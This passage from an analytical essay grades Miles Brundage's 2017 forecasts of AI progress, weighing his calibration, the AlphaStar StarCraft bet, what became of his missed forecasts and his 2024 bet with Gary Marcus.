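Brundage was not surprised that he had been too optimistic, because he considered himself "pretty bullish about AI". He cited Amara's law, a saying by the futurist Roy Amara that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

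He also saw a weakness in this lesson. He had set no upper limit on some forecasts, such as those for *Montezuma's Revenge* and Labyrinth, so no amount of progress could have shown that he was too cautious.

The problem goes further than his two examples. Seven of the eleven graded forecasts could fail only if AI achieved too little, and all four misses were among those seven. Faster progress than he expected could have made the other four false, which were the three ranges for Atari scores and "no human-level AI", but all four came true. We can infer little from the fact that all his misses overestimated progress, because most of his forecasts could fail only in that way.

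The number of misses is better evidence. Brundage's confidence levels for the seven one-sided forecasts add up to 4.8 expected successes, but he got three. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer about 14% of the time. His 2016 forecast for the median Atari score was also too optimistic, at least under the single-setting rule he later stated. So he was probably too optimistic, but the evidence is weak.

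Brundage decided to correct for this only "somewhat". He thought that underestimating technical progress was riskier than overestimating it, so he preferred to err slightly on the high side. He argued that most of the steps society should take if it expects rapid progress, such as funding more research on safety, ethics and policy or improving the social safety net, are worth taking anyway.

This is a good reason to prepare for fast progress, but not to state higher probabilities. A government can prepare for something with a 30% chance of happening without anyone calling it 70%. If forecasters raise their probabilities out of caution, readers can't tell how likely the forecasters really think the event is, and may add a safety margin of their own.

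### Experts, familiar fields and trend lines

The eleven forecasts show large differences when grouped by what they were based on. The groups come from the table above, and some of them are inferred.

| Basis | Forecasts graded | Expected to come true | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 4 | 2.7 | 4 | .113 |
| Impression | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | .205 |
| Experts | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | .425 |

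The trend forecasts did best, as Brundage said. But all four were about Atari, the field he knew best, so we can't tell from the table how much the trend lines helped and how much his familiarity did. He relied on experts for his forecast about *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, and missed. This is only one case, but it suggests that the basis of a forecast mattered more than his knowledge of the field.

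The table also makes extrapolating from trends look more reliable than it was. Ape-X alone made two of the four forecasts true, and extrapolation had also produced the over-optimistic forecast for 2016.

He was still impressed by "the power of simple extrapolations" and thought he might make more of them. One example he had in mind was a recent paper by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, who had found that many deep-learning systems improve predictably as they get more training data.

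The forecasts based on impressions include two that Brundage later considered too easy, on human-level AI and AlphaGo. Without those two, one of the remaining three came true, and the group's score is .337.

In his review, Brundage explained why he had trusted the wrong experts. He spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, and some of them worried because they thought the technology was advancing quickly. So the experts he met were more optimistic about progress than the field as a whole. For speech recognition, he had relied on a single expert's optimism from about a year and a half before the review. He resolved to seek out sceptics.

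He also planned to limit future forecasts to subjects he had spent significant time on. He had been considering forecasts about continuous control, the branch of deep reinforcement learning that deals with smooth movements such as a robot's, but now had doubts because he had read the papers in that area less carefully.

Brundage already knew both of these principles. In June 2017 he was interviewed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He advised newcomers to consult surveys of experts to see the reasonable range of opinion, and to be as modest as possible in areas where they had little expertise (Wiblin, 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*). He had followed neither piece of advice when he made his speech forecast five months earlier.

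### The StarCraft bet

The forecast Brundage had left open in January 2018 shows how much trouble vague wording can cause. He had given a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. When he made the forecast, he wrote that he didn't know how best to measure this, because such a match could take many forms.

In early November 2018 this still looked doubtful. When DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals was asked at a convention whether people could play against the company's *StarCraft II* system that day, he replied that it was "still a bit early in the research", according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

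Less than six weeks later, on 12 December, the system, AlphaStar, won five straight games against the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch. DeepMind kept the result secret. After another week of training, AlphaStar won five more games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on 19 December. DeepMind (2019) announced both results on 24 January and called AlphaStar the first AI to defeat a top professional player.

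The win over TLO is the weaker evidence because he had to play Protoss instead of Zerg, his usual race, and the three races in *StarCraft II* play very differently. He had practised about a hundred games as Protoss. Synced (2019) quotes him as calling his Protoss "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of players.

Critics raised two objections that apply to both series. The first was that a program that can act faster or more precisely than professionals, who make more than 300 actions a minute, may win fights without having a better strategy. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's rate of actions, but perhaps not enough. The second was that AlphaStar could see more of the map at once than its opponents, who had to move their view around.

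DeepMind removed the second advantage for a live game on 24 January, and MaNa won. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* links AlphaStar's loss to the restricted view. That may be right, but one game against a different version of AlphaStar can't show how much the wider view had helped in the other ten.

AlphaStar was also not yet better than every human. Vinyals estimated in October 2019 that 50 to 100 players worldwide could probably still beat it (Fortune, 2019). The researcher David Churchill told Smithsonian Magazine that it had beaten only lower-tier professionals, the equivalent of "benchwarmers in the NBA".

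Brundage's forecast should count as true. It required an AI system to beat a professional by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar had done that by 19 December. The forecast did not require the win to be announced by then, the system's speed to be limited or the opponent to be one of the very best players. Brundage had counted his Atari forecasts as true because he had set no condition about computing power, and the same standard applies here.

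However, the verdict doesn't affect his score, because a 50% forecast adds .25 to the sum whether or not it comes true. Including this one would move his corrected average from .211 to .214 either way.

It did matter for his bet on the same question with the blogger behind Nintil, who bet $100 that no program would beat StarCraft professionals in 2018. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* dates the bet to 4 January 2017, the day Brundage published his forecasts. The two set the resolution date at 15 May 2019 so that they could count a 2018 victory that became public later. A program did win in 2018, and the delay in announcing it caused no problem for the bet.

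The bettors had not written down what would make a match fair. Nintil's author thinks the bet implicitly assumed fair conditions for entering commands, and that AlphaStar might have won because it was faster. The list still gives the result as "Unclear", although its author updated it in December 2025 or later.

Other forecasters had expected a longer wait. On Metaculus, 258 people answered the question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, and their combined median was 8 August 2019. Metaculus resolved the question as 24 January 2019, the date of the announcement, which was just earlier than the middle half of the forecast. Brundage had written in 2017 that he would be less surprised by an early win than some people, and his optimism was justified in this case.

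### What became of the misses

An AI system reached the score Brundage had forecast for *Montezuma's Revenge* about ten months after his deadline. In October 2018 OpenAI published random network distillation, a technique that gives a system a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which encourages it to explore before it earns any points. The system averaged about 8,150 points, well above the roughly 5,700 the forecast required.

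In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 Atari games. Brundage could not have predicted from his trend lines when that would happen, because the median score can double while scores on the hardest games barely improve.

His StarCraft tournament forecast was a year early. Facebook's program CherryPi came second in the 2018 contest and used a neural network to help choose its strategy.

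Transfer learning also broke through in 2018, in language. Researchers trained a network on a large body of text and adapted it to particular tasks with much less data. Ruder, who had just advised Brundage to count the forecast as a failure, co-wrote one of the first influential papers on this approach that January, and Google's BERT made it standard later in the year. Brundage was nearly right about transfer learning, but the breakthrough didn't come from either of the two techniques he had named.

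Speech recognition took longer, arriving about five years after Brundage's deadline. He had guessed that it might need a few hundred thousand hours of transcribed speech, and that was a good guess. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours and came close to the accuracy of professional transcribers in English, including on recordings unlike its training data.

None of this changes the verdicts, because a year is a large error in a one-year forecast, and systems eventually pass most fixed thresholds in a field that keeps improving. But it does help explain the errors. Brundage had mostly picked problems that researchers were about to solve, and had given them too little time.

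By contrast, a forecast about Go that had looked safe came to look less so. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human in normal play. Pelrine used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to attack KataGo.

This does not disprove Brundage's forecast. He limited it to systems very similar to the AlphaGo that played in Seoul, which learned from human games before it played against itself. He explicitly excluded systems trained only by self-play, which is how KataGo was trained. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, so nobody could try a similar attack on it.

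But KataGo's defeats weaken the reasoning in his review. He wrote there that if a new Go program lost to a human, the fault would lie with its developers, because others had already shown that strongly superhuman play was possible. Pelrine showed that a program can be superhuman in ordinary games and still lose to a person who knows its weaknesses. Brundage himself described the general problem in the April 2018 interview with Y Combinator. He said that neural networks can do very well on a single comparison with humans yet fail when conditions change slightly or someone deliberately interferes.

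### Later forecasts

Brundage ended the review with "To be continued" and put his confidence in that at 70%. He wasn't sure whether he would publish a list for 2018, but said he would try to be more specific if he did. In June 2026, more than eight years later, the review was still the newest post on that blog. The forecast had not strictly failed, because he had set no deadline.

Brundage also didn't grade at least one older forecast on the blog when it came due. In 2016 he had tweeted that neural networks might train 100 times faster within three years. In January 2017 he specified that this meant new hardware and methods would match early-2016 results in a hundredth of the time on at least 8 of 10 image and language benchmarks chosen by experts. He planned to check the forecast in early 2019.

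In interviews from these years, Brundage showed more interest in what AI might make possible than in dates. He told Wiblin in the June 2017 podcast that his aim was "not necessarily" to predict but to "understand what's plausible". He thought it was very difficult to say with high confidence what would happen and when, but that people could prepare for many risks without knowing. He didn't mention his list of forecasts, even when Wiblin asked near the end about improving people's ability to forecast technology.

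In April 2018, three months after the grading, he told Y Combinator that people should have "some humility about what you can predict" when a technology has so many possible uses. He recommended reading research papers to see which techniques were close to wide use.

By 2019 he was working at OpenAI and returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast with two colleagues. The topics and highlights listed for the episode, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, include likely AI capabilities over the next 5 to 20 years, but not his 2017 forecasts or how he graded them. In one highlight he said that many questions about AI are uncertain, but that people can be fairly sure of some features, such as how easy it is to copy a trained system.

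Brundage made a much bolder public forecast on 30 December 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, in a bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by then. They include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

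Three of the tasks are much harder to judge: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, each with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of these three even if it succeeds at all the others.

If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Among his 2017 forecasts, he was that confident only that nobody would build human-level AI within the year. The 91% is a rough guide to his confidence in the bet, because both men promised to donate their sums whatever happened, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

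The terms reflect several of his lessons. The two men left out robotics, partly because Brundage had followed it less closely. They agreed on a panel of judges and a reasonable cost for each task, around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage had also found a sceptic to bet against, although that is different from giving a sceptic's views more weight. Once again, he can be wrong only by expecting too much progress.

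The bet remains open until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months after that to decide. A forecast from January 2025 in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. It was made within weeks of the bet and doesn't reflect the progress since.
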